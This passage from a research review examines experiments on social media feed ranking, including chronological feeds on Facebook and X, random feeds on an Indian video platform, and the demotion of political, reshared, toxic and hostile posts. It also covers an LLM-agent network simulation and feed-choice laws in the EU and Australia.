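| Students without an account, for everyone to leave | would pay $67 | would pay $39 |
| Share of users who would be better off without the platform | 64% | 48% |

The standard way to value a free product is to ask how much people would need to be paid to give it up. By that method, TikTok is worth $59 a month to the average user. The method assumes that someone who gives up the product loses only the use of it. If the average user would need $59 to quit alone but would pay $28 for everyone to quit, then a month as the only person without TikTok must be $87 worse for her than a month in which nobody has it. The same calculation gives $57 for Instagram. When asked why they stayed, users most often cited fear of missing out.

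The exact amounts are uncertain. Students put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would happen at only about 45%, and people may be careless with money they don't expect to spend. But those who thought it more likely were even keener on everyone leaving, which is the opposite of what you'd expect from carelessness. The main analysis leaves out students who failed attention checks or regretted their answers, though Bursztyn and colleagues say including them doesn't change the findings.

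Students might also have been expressing disapproval of technology companies, or reacting to the way the questions were worded. When the researchers ran the same experiment on navigation and map apps, students wanted to keep them. This makes odd wording an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against disapproval, because few people think their friends spend too much time looking at maps. A student who would pay $28 to get her classmates off TikTok might be paying partly for what she thinks is good for them.

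A four-week break shared with a whole campus may also appeal to people who would hate to lose the app permanently. But a campus deactivation would leave friends at other universities online, so Bursztyn and colleagues argue that they have, if anything, underestimated how much people would like the platform to disappear. The version that the *American Economic Review* published in December 2025 reports the same reversal from positive to negative welfare. These results don't show how people outside American colleges would answer.

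The experiment is about whether a platform exists, not how it ranks posts. A chronological TikTok could be just as hard to leave alone.

### When the repair doesn't fit the cause

A platform that suspects it is serving Feed B needs to find out whether users benefit from longer sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably good but moreish. The platform can also insert breaks, which give the reflective self a chance to decide, and measure how many people leave. It can also track whether people return, since in this model they do so only if they expect to gain.

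That last test fails in a collective trap. The average TikTok user in the experiment would come back every day because staying away alone would cost her $59 a month, and a platform would take her daily visits as proof that she was happy. This failure is serious because platforms tend to trust retention over clicks and likes. Asking whether she enjoyed a session may not help either, because she could enjoy every one and still prefer that nobody had the app.

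Besbes and colleagues propose testing a user's interest in a niche item by showing it beside a popular one, which is meant to keep the test safe. This relies on users choosing what they value most. If the niche item is a gambling stream, a user who can't resist it will pick it every time, so the popular item offers no protection, and the platform will wrongly conclude that the user values the stream.

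Immorlica and colleagues propose ranking by quality, so that creators have no reason to add tricks. They show that when users differ a lot, this can even produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. Platforms can't observe quality directly, so they would have to estimate it from occasional user feedback. Ranking by a perfect estimate would still run into the *Lawrence of Arabia* problem, because some users would leave to gamble even if creators made excellent documentaries.

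A remedy for a collective trap has to reach many people at once, and Bursztyn and colleagues want regulators to assess which products create one. Removing a product would take it away from users who are glad it exists. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a host banning all the snacks, which they argue a sensible host wouldn't do. A narrower remedy would make it easier to stay off the product, for instance by letting people without an account see invitations and group messages. Companies have an incentive to make staying off harder, and Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark texts from people without an iPhone. Improving the feed could even make the trap worse, because if a better feed attracts more students, those who stay off the app miss more.

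## Switching off personalised ranking

Many critics of engagement ranking would rather remove it than repair it. A chronological feed has no weights for a company to get wrong, and angry replies don't push a post higher. It also appeals to legislators, who can require it without defining a good feed. In three large experiments, researchers switched off personalised ranking for people who were used to it. In one of them, they also switched it on for people who had been without it, and only that change affected political opinions.

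### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Before the US election of November 2020, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to let outside academics change the feeds of consenting users. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues tested a chronological feed and published the results in *Science* in July 2023. They recruited American adults through invitations at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the ordinary ranked feed. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce political polarization, but also to leave people less informed about the campaign and less likely to take part in it.

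People with chronological feeds used the platforms less. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the project's own summary, compares both groups with the average American user. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than that average, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Dividing 1.37 by 1.73 gives 0.79, so the chronological feed cut time spent by about 21%. (Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) puts the fall at 73%, apparently by misreading the same comparison.)

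Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer reports that time on TikTok rose by 36%, or 2.19 hours over the whole study, and time on YouTube by 20%, or 5.63 hours. A platform that dropped personalised ranking while its rivals kept it could expect to lose some of its users' time to those rivals, where users would see some of the same kind of content as before.

The content of the feeds changed too, and not all in one direction.

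| Kind of post | Share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological order | Share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

The changes are relative, so content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% of a Facebook feed to about 4.4%. On Instagram the rise was not statistically significant, according to Iyer.

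Facebook's chronological feed therefore showed more civil but less reliable content than the ranked one. The ranking rewarded comments, which favours quarrels, but it also demoted material that the company's integrity teams had identified as harmful or false. Switching off the ranking removes both effects, which is a likely reason for the difference. Keeping the demotions without favouring quarrels requires a different ranking.

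Facebook's chronological feed also drew a larger share of its posts from politically moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The share from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other political side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their dislike of the other party, views on issues, political knowledge or whether they said they had voted. Pan concluded that the chronological feed was not a simple fix for polarization.

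Guess and colleagues offered several explanations. Three months may have been too short, particularly for people who had used Facebook for years, and the United States in an election season may be an unusual setting. Participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, so the ranking could have shown them the posts they shared. This problem affects any experiment that changes one reader's feed at a time. People were still writing posts for an audience with ranked feeds, and the political parties that had complained to Facebook about having to go negative had no reason to stop. The experiment measured what happens when one person leaves the ranked feed. If everyone left at once, people would have different reasons to post, and the effects could be larger or go in another direction.

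Meta's role in the project also raised some concern. The academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration from outside, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### Facebook changed the ordinary feed halfway through

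An experiment like this needs a stable feed for comparison, but Facebook changed its feed during the study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the control group's feed, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

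Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta data to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. From election day, 3 November 2020, until 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of those views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year they examined. Much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage might therefore have been temporary.

As a rough estimate, if the emergency changes caused the entire 24% drop and it applied to the whole experiment, untrustworthy sources would normally have made up about 3.4% of the ranked feed, not 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would then be only 28% higher, instead of 69%. The true correction could be smaller or larger. Applying 24% to the whole experiment is too much, because the drop began about six weeks into the thirteen-week period. But Bagchi and colleagues think a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the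 effect, which would make 24% too little. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, one by ratings of news outlets and the other by whether a user had two or more reports against them.

So the criticism probably shrinks the finding about untrustworthy content without reversing it. Its effect on the finding about attitudes is less clear, because the control group used an unusually cautious version of Facebook for about half the study, and a comparison with the usual version might have come out differently.

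Guess and colleagues had written in the original paper that a different ranking system might have changed their results. *Science* ran an editorial to alert readers to the problem, but its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted, according to *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a news report reposted on Slashdot. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing. Even so, a platform can change its algorithm at any time without telling anyone, even when the researchers studying it have committed to a preregistered plan. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could even improve its feed because it knew researchers were watching.

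### Switching X's algorithm on, and off

Everyone in the Facebook experiment had already been using a ranked feed, so Guess and colleagues could only test the effect of removing it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both turning ranking on and turning it off. They didn't need X's help, because users could already choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed.

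In July 2023 the researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed they were using. About 76% used For You, the default, and 24% used Following. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, so some had to switch, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and about 85% said they had mostly or always used the feed they were given.

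| Share of people who, at the end, | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
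| followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, but none between the last two are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on and fell by 0.06 when it was switched off, though the fall could be due to chance.

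An effect of 0.12 is small. As the table shows, it means that for every hundred people who switched to the ranked feed, roughly five or six more rejected the Trump investigations and seven more did not have a good opinion of Zelensky. A shortage of data doesn't explain why switching the ranked feed off had no effect, because that comparison included about three times as many people.

Neither change affected party identification or affective polarization (dislike of the opposing political side), which matches the Facebook experiment. Opinions about current events are probably easier to change than party loyalty, and the Facebook team had concentrated on attitudes of the latter kind. Most of the shift on X occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

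The researchers also collected the first 100 posts in both feeds from participants who installed a browser extension. The ranked feed cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and entertainment rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one, so the algorithm didn't make the average feed conservative. It showed everyone more conservative posts, and the people who responded were mostly those already inclined to agree.

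### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow while the algorithm is on. For example, For You might show a man several posts by a conservative activist he has never heard of, and he might like them and follow the account. When he later returns to the chronological feed, he still sees the activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts he follows.

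The data fit this account. People who moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones or news outlets. The researchers also worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had not (a wide margin of error, from 2.6 to 15.5 points). People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had followed before.

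The Zelensky figures in the table above are another hint that a few weeks of ranking were enough to change opinions, and that going back to the chronological feed didn't undo the change. Three of the four groups ended up at about 40%, and only the people who had stayed on the chronological feed were at 33%.

But the people who began on the chronological feed had gone out of their way to choose it, and they were a little older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish to control what one sees. The experiment also shows that the algorithm changed both whom people followed and what they thought, but not that the first change caused the second, as the explanation assumes. One way to test this would be to have some people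 unfollow every account they had found through the algorithm when they switch it off.

If the explanation is right, it helps make sense of the Facebook result. After years of ranked feeds, participants' friends, groups and pages reflected what the ranking had suggested, and three months of a newest-first feed could not undo those choices. It would also explain why people who left Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarized, since deactivating an account removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. It doesn't follow that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone's politics, because X was an unusually political platform and its owner's preferences may have influenced what it promoted.

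### Random posts on an Indian platform

A chronological feed still depends on whom the user follows. To remove the user's tastes as well, a researcher has to replace the posts themselves. Kalra (2025) did this in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, on an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users, which she gives the pseudonym TipTop. Users rarely follow one another and mostly use the platform to find posts to forward on WhatsApp, such as devotional pictures and good-morning greetings.

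From February to December 2023, the platform gave 2 million randomly chosen users a feed of randomly drawn posts, while another 6 million kept the personalised feed. The system did this by replacing each person's record of tastes with a random one close to the average, so people received roughly the average user's mix of posts. Kalra analysed about 232,000 active users of the Hindi version. They had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one, which avoids a weakness of the Facebook study, whose participants had volunteered.

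Kalra studied what happened to "toxic" posts, which she identified with Google's Perspective software. It rates how likely a text is to drive people out of a discussion. Most of the toxic political posts on the platform attacked Muslims.

In the first month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts than the others, who saw 19 on average. But their time on the platform fell by 35%, from nearly 7 hours a month to about 4.5. Part of the drop in toxic posts occurred because people viewed 14% fewer posts overall. The proportion of posts that were toxic fell by only about 15%.

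The average also combines opposite effects on different people. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic content, those with random feeds saw about half as many toxic posts as those with personalised feeds, who saw 38 a month. Among users who had previously seen the least, the number rose from 10 a month to 13. Personalisation had been protecting this second group, because an engagement-ranked feed learns to leave out hateful posts for people who never linger on them. A random feed doesn't use this or any other information about what people engage with.

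People shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller fall than the 27% drop in the number they saw. Kalra estimates that the chance of someone sharing a toxic post they had seen rose by 18%. Users who liked such material seem to have sought it out and shared more of what they could find. Those with little interest in it saw more but did not share more. In a later survey, the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable, with enough precision to rule out differences of about 5 percentage points.

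Kalra concludes that people share toxic posts mostly because of fixed tastes. In a model she fitted to the data, a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. The raw results look more favourable because they include people who turned away from the platform. The heaviest consumers of toxic posts cut their viewing most, by 23%, and reported spending more time on other apps. The platform can therefore look less toxic partly because these users now see such content elsewhere.

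The experiment showed users random posts for almost a year, which is long for this research, though most of these figures describe the first month. It provides little evidence about whether years of personalised hateful content could change someone's tastes, since the users already had theirs when it began. Random posts are also a harsher replacement than anyone proposes, because people who lose personalised ranking on X or Instagram still get posts from accounts they chose.

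### Six reforms on a simulated platform

All three experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users. Outside researchers can't reorganise a whole platform to see what its users would do, but they can simulate one. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulates a social network with 500 users. Each is a language model playing a person whose age, income, religion and party are drawn from a large American election survey. At each step, one user writes a post about a news story, reposts something or follows someone. Each user's feed has ten posts, five from accounts the user follows and five from strangers. Popular posts from strangers are more likely to be shown.

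After 10,000 steps, the network had three familiar problems. About 92% of follows stayed within the same political group. A tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11) and reposts (0.09). Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms, in stronger forms than a real company would probably accept.

| Reform | Result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | Attention much more equal, but more closely tied to partisanship |
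| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention somewhat more equal, otherwise no change |
| Favour posts from political opponents | Little effect |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning ("bridging") | Partisans less favoured and slightly more following across parties, but attention slightly less equal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | More following and reposting, but the same overall pattern |
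| Hide users' biographies | Little effect |

The newest-first feed reduced inequality in follower counts more than any other reform. The most popular user had 203 followers in the original network and 56 in this one. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Popular posts no longer became more popular just because the feed kept showing them. But users still followed their own side, and partisan users had a greater advantage than before.

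Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is bland. The cause could also be statistical. In the original network, a few users became very popular for reasons that had little to do with their politics, and such outliers can hide a weak pattern. When followers are spread more evenly, the same mild preference for partisans produces a higher correlation.

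They conclude that the problems come more from the structure of social media than from its algorithms, because reposting both spreads heated posts and determines whom people discover and follow. This goes further than their results. They describe the original network as having no recommendation algorithm, but half of every feed was strangers' posts chosen by popularity, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. Removing it eliminated much of the inequality. Their argument is stronger for the separation of the parties, which survived all six reforms. The "chronological" reform also differs from the feeds that lawmakers and campaigners have in mind, since it filled half the feed with the latest posts from strangers.

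A larger question is whether artificial users behave enough like people. A language model told that it is a Republican accountant from Ohio may follow other Republicans more faithfully than a real one would, because it has little other information to act on. The simulation also leaves out users losing interest and doing something else, so it can't show whether people would use the platform less, as they did in the Facebook and Indian experiments. Larooij and Törnberg got the same general patterns with two other language models, but those models could share the same faults. The researchers present their findings as a starting point and say that such simulations are hard to check against reality.

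In a later project, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose contributors include Meta staff, 13,835 artificial users reacted to real posts from X over 20 steps. They engaged more with verified news when the feed contained more of it, and more still when it appeared near the top. The project checked the first result against a comparable experiment with people, which found an effect in the same direction. That is encouraging for simulations of how people react to individual posts, but it doesn't test whether artificial users build realistic networks over thousands of steps, which Larooij and Törnberg's conclusions depend on.

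### Laws that require a choice

Legislators have so far preferred to give users an alternative to personalised ranking rather than ban it. The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Platforms can comply by offering, for example, a chronological feed of followed accounts or a list of the most popular posts in the user's country. The list would still be ranked by engagement, but by everyone's rather than the user's own.

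The effect of an option to switch off personalised ranking also depends on how the platform presents it, since an option that resets itself would have little effect even on people who want it. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram had offered a feed without profiling but returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the alternative easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it.

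Australia's Parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The act includes a choice over feeds, called "My Feed, My Way", with a transition period of 12 months. This choice is a small part of a broad law that, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), obliges online services, including games and AI chatbots, to reduce the risk of foreseeable harm. The minor Greens party, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, got the maximum penalty raised from 109 million Australian dollars to 5% of a company's global revenue.

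The US ambassador, David Brat, objected that vague definitions of harm and such large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the law authoritarian and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. These objections mainly concern the general duty to prevent harm. A rule that lets users choose how their feeds are ordered doesn't require anyone to decide which posts are harmful.

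The experiments suggest that people who switch off personalised ranking will probably spend less time on the platform, which some of them want. They may also see more unreliable material, as users did on Facebook, or more news, as on X. Switching probably won't change their politics within a few months. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, it would most help people who switch before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow. Few people will switch that early under a law that leaves ranking on by default.

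### Do people want a chronological feed?

Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed in 2018 and now runs Instagram, objected in September 2026 that brands and publishers crowd out friends in a chronological feed. He has a commercial reason to prefer ranking, but simple arithmetic supports his claim. Suppose a woman follows 100 friends who each post once a week and five publishers who each post 20 times a day. She gets about 14 posts a day from friends and 100 from publishers, so seven-eighths of her feed comes from five accounts, and each of them can get more of her attention by posting more often.

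Similarly, in the data from X, news organisations' share of the chronological feed was more than twice their share of the ranked one. The problem would be worse on Facebook. The Tech Policy Press commentary *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that Facebook's feed draws on pages, groups and friends' comments as well as friends' posts, and that a purely chronological version would include all of them with no penalty for people who post constantly.

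This is a good objection to the simplest kind of chronological feed, but a platform can solve the problem without predicting engagement. If the feed showed only each account's latest post of the day, the same woman would see 14 posts from friends and five from publishers. A separate tab for friends would work too. X's ranking already lowers the scores of repeated authors for a similar reason.

Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which made toxic posts and very frequent posters less prominent. According to the university, the diversified extremity feed lowered exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

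More Americans say they prefer chronological feeds (46%) than algorithmic ones (26%), according to a poll in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users of social media, the order is reversed, with 38% preferring chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. Because the poll was taken at one moment, it can't show whether these people use social media so much because ranking suits them, or whether ranking made them heavy users and they grew to like what they were used to.

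Many people who say they prefer a chronological feed don't use one. On X in 2023, only 24% of the active users in Gauthier and colleagues' study had chosen it, although it was one tap away. Active X users are not typical Americans, and frequent users in the poll were keener on ranking, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the poll's. Some people may not know about the setting, or may never get round to changing it. Others may like the idea of a chronological feed more than the feed itself.

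Platforms get most of their evidence from the people who disagree with the majority here. Someone who spends four hours a day on an app produces many times more clicks and replies than someone who spends ten minutes. If a company compares two feeds by total time spent, the heavy user's reaction counts for 24 times as much as the light user's, whereas an opinion poll counts each of them once.

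## Showing less of certain content: politics, reshares, toxicity and hostility

On an earnings call on 27 January 2021, three weeks after the Capitol riot, Mark Zuckerberg said people didn't want "politics and fighting" to take over their experience, according to Social Media Today. Facebook could act on this complaint without giving up ranking, simply by recognising political posts and showing fewer of them. Other platforms and researchers have tried showing less of other content, including reshared posts, rude posts and attacks on political opponents. The results depend heavily on what else disappears along with the unwanted posts.

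### Facebook turns down politics

Anna Stepanov, who had taken the proposal on reshares to Zuckerberg the year before, announced the first tests. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) wrote in *Political Content in Feeds*, a post Meta updated until 2025, that Facebook would temporarily show less political content to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States, then survey them. The tests exempted posts from government agencies and Covid-19 information from health authorities. In August, Facebook began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, and more weight to the chance that a user would react negatively.

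In January 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents about how Meta had demoted posts on "sensitive" topics. According to the extracts in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, Zuckerberg and Meta's board were tired of accusations of political bias, and in late 2021 they chose the most drastic of several options, telling staff to demote these posts as much as possible. Facebook had publicly described putting "less emphasis" on comments and shares, but according to an internal document, it had removed all the weight on both for these posts.

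Politics became less visible on Facebook, but reputable news outlets were hurt most. CNN and Fox News lost 40% to 60% of their engagement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. The Examiner also says engagement with less trustworthy outlets rose, but the Journal, as quoted by Techdirt, says views of those outlets fell by less. Users disliked the change and complained more about misinformation. They also donated less through Facebook's charity fundraising tool in the first half of 2022. About 60% of American users thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics, the same as before.

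According to Techdirt, reputable news was lost because established outlets do much of the reporting on sensitive topics. Demoting those topics affects most posts from a newspaper that covers Congress every day, but only a few from a page that mixes celebrity gossip with an occasional false rumour.

Facebook had also misjudged the complaint. Zuckerberg had mentioned "politics and fighting", but the company had built a filter only for politics. According to an internal presentation, most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, but disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it.

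By the end of June 2022, Zuckerberg ended the harsh version, which had run in the US and Canada. In July, Facebook adopted the milder version worldwide, which put less emphasis on comments and shares for political posts. People who tried it earlier had said in surveys that they saw less of the content they didn't find valuable. Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Journal that the company had tested various approaches and settled on one that reduced politics while giving people what they wanted (The Washington Times, 2023).

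Meta said politics made up less than 3% of what people saw by then, down from 6% around the 2020 election. These figures depend on how Meta defines political content. The academics who ran the 2020 experiment classified more than twice as much of their participants' feeds as political, though those participants were unusually heavy users.

### What happened to news afterwards

Data from outside the company confirm that news lost a great deal of visibility, but differ on which outlets lost most. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* compared reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations with reactions to posts by 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by 78% while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. The news outlets hadn't cut back on posting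 and Facebook hadn't lost users, so a change in ranking is the most likely cause.

Low-quality outlets lost the most reactions, whereas the Journal had reported larger losses for reputable ones. Both could be right, because the Journal was describing views under a harsher policy that lasted some months, while the researchers counted reactions over three years and used outside ratings of quality instead of Facebook's. Low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post over the whole period from 2016, compared with 915 for high-quality ones, and may have depended more on the comments and shares that Facebook stopped rewarding.

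Meta stopped demoting civic content on 7 January 2025, two months after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Adam Mosseri had long argued that Instagram and Threads shouldn't recommend political posts from accounts people don't follow. He said he changed his mind because many people had made clear that they wanted such posts, and because it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around political content (The Washington Times, 2025). The timing suggests that Meta's relations with the incoming administration mattered too. Facebook users can still choose to see less politics in their settings.

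Reactions to news then recovered, especially for low-quality outlets. Some of this recovery may reflect ordinary interest in a new government, since it had begun around the election and the data end in mid-February 2025.

### A feed without reshares

A platform can filter posts by how they reach people, which avoids having to decide what counts as political. Reshares were an obvious target because Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation was unusually common among them.

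For three months around the 2020 election, Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues tested Facebook feeds with no reshared posts on a random group of consenting American users. They ran the test alongside their experiment on chronological feeds and published the results in *Science* in 2023 as *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*.

Users whose feeds had no reshares saw much less content from untrustworthy sources, but also much less political news of every kind. They clicked and reacted less. By the end, they knew less about recent news than users who still had reshares, though Guess and colleagues were unsure whether this would hold for all Facebook users. Removing reshares did not measurably change users' political attitudes.

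The loss of knowledge makes sense if many people get news on Facebook mainly because friends share it. Someone who follows no newspapers may still read an article about a new voting deadline because her sister shared it. People also reshare rumours, so removing reshares removes news articles along with the rumours.

Facebook's staff had proposed a narrower rule that would demote only posts two or more reshares away from the original. That rule would not have demoted the sister's article if she shared it directly from the newspaper's page. The experiment doesn't show how well such a rule would work. Facebook's emergency changes to the ordinary feed also affected this experiment's comparison group.

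### Hiding rude posts

In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, McCrosky and colleagues in the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them. Software scored each text from 0 to 1, and the extension hid anything that scored 0.2 or above. A score of 0.2 means that about two people in ten would consider the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. One of the researchers described the experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

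This made a typical user's feed about as mild as feeds at the 2nd percentile of toxicity before the experiment. The mix of subjects hardly changed across 26 categories, so, unlike on Facebook, people didn't lose politics or news along with the insults.

Users with the milder feed spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. An index combining nine measures of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, enough to move a user from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The effect was strongest on Facebook and weakest on YouTube.

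A platform therefore has a financial reason to leave toxic posts up, even if nobody at the company likes them. Some of the time that platforms lost went to competitors such as Reddit, so a company that removes toxic posts bears the whole cost while its rivals gain users.

The benefits also spread to other people, because users who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic posts themselves, although the extension never hid anything they had written. If a platform showed everyone fewer toxic posts, people would presumably post less toxic material, an effect that can't be measured in an experiment on 742 scattered users.

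The 9% loss may also overstate what a platform would lose, because the extension could only hide posts. A platform could fill the gaps with its next-best posts and keep some of the time that users would otherwise spend elsewhere.

Spending less time on a milder feed doesn't mean that people are worse off, because they can click on toxic posts out of curiosity without enjoying them. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid for a future task that involved reading similar posts. If toxic posts were simply more enjoyable, people should have asked for less. The results were mixed, and some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure.

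How much engagement a platform has to give up depends on how it reduces toxicity. Kalra simulated versions of the random feed on the Indian platform in which only part of each feed was random. People who had seen the most toxic content shared much less of it only when at least 80% of the feed was random, mainly because they engaged less with the platform.

### Moving hostile posts down, or up

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a much narrower filter in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). They moved hostile political posts down people's X feeds without deleting them, and in a parallel experiment moved them up.

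A language model picked out the political posts, then checked each one for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy. These include partisan animosity, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased judgment of political facts. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. A post calling the other party traitors who deserve a beating would probably count as hostile, but harsh criticism of a tax plan normally would not.

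The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans whose X feeds were at least 5% political in July and August 2024. A browser extension changed nothing for three days, then re-ranked the treatment groups' feeds for a week. 1,256 people completed the study. Before the changes, about a third of the political posts they saw were hostile, and these hostile posts made up 10.6% of all the posts they saw. The table compares each treatment group with its own control group.

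| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed after the experiment (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed in the feed (0–100) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |
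| Repost rate, control and treatment | 0.74% and 0.46% | 0.52% and 1.07% |
| Like rate, control and treatment | 4.96% and 4.15% | 4.48% and 5.46% |

The effects on warmth, anger and sadness are statistically significant, but the differences in reposts and likes are not. Two degrees of warmth is a small change, which Piccardi and colleagues equate to about three years of the rise in American polarization. It is larger than the change produced by three months of chronological ordering on Facebook. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the true gain from moving hostile posts down could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

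The experiment measured warmth only during the week and the day after, so it can't show whether the effect lasts. The effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared by the final survey. All participants used X on a computer, and the results may not apply to phones, to people who see little politics, or to times quieter than an election summer.

Piccardi and colleagues say that any effect on engagement is probably small, but their data are weaker on this point than on warmth. The repost rate fell by 38% in relative terms when hostile posts were moved down, and the experiment was too small to tell whether that was chance. Much smaller changes matter to platforms such as Instagram.

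A better reason to expect only a small loss of engagement is that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts got more than other posts. If that holds generally, a platform could replace a hostile political post with a civil one and lose little engagement. It would lose more by replacing it with a nonpolitical post, which is roughly what Facebook did.

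### A feed that turns down the loudest users

A team led by William Brady at Northwestern University targeted both the most frequent posters and the tone of individual posts. The team used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers could design the algorithms instead of rearranging posts that a company's algorithm had picked. *Nature* published the results in 2026 as *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

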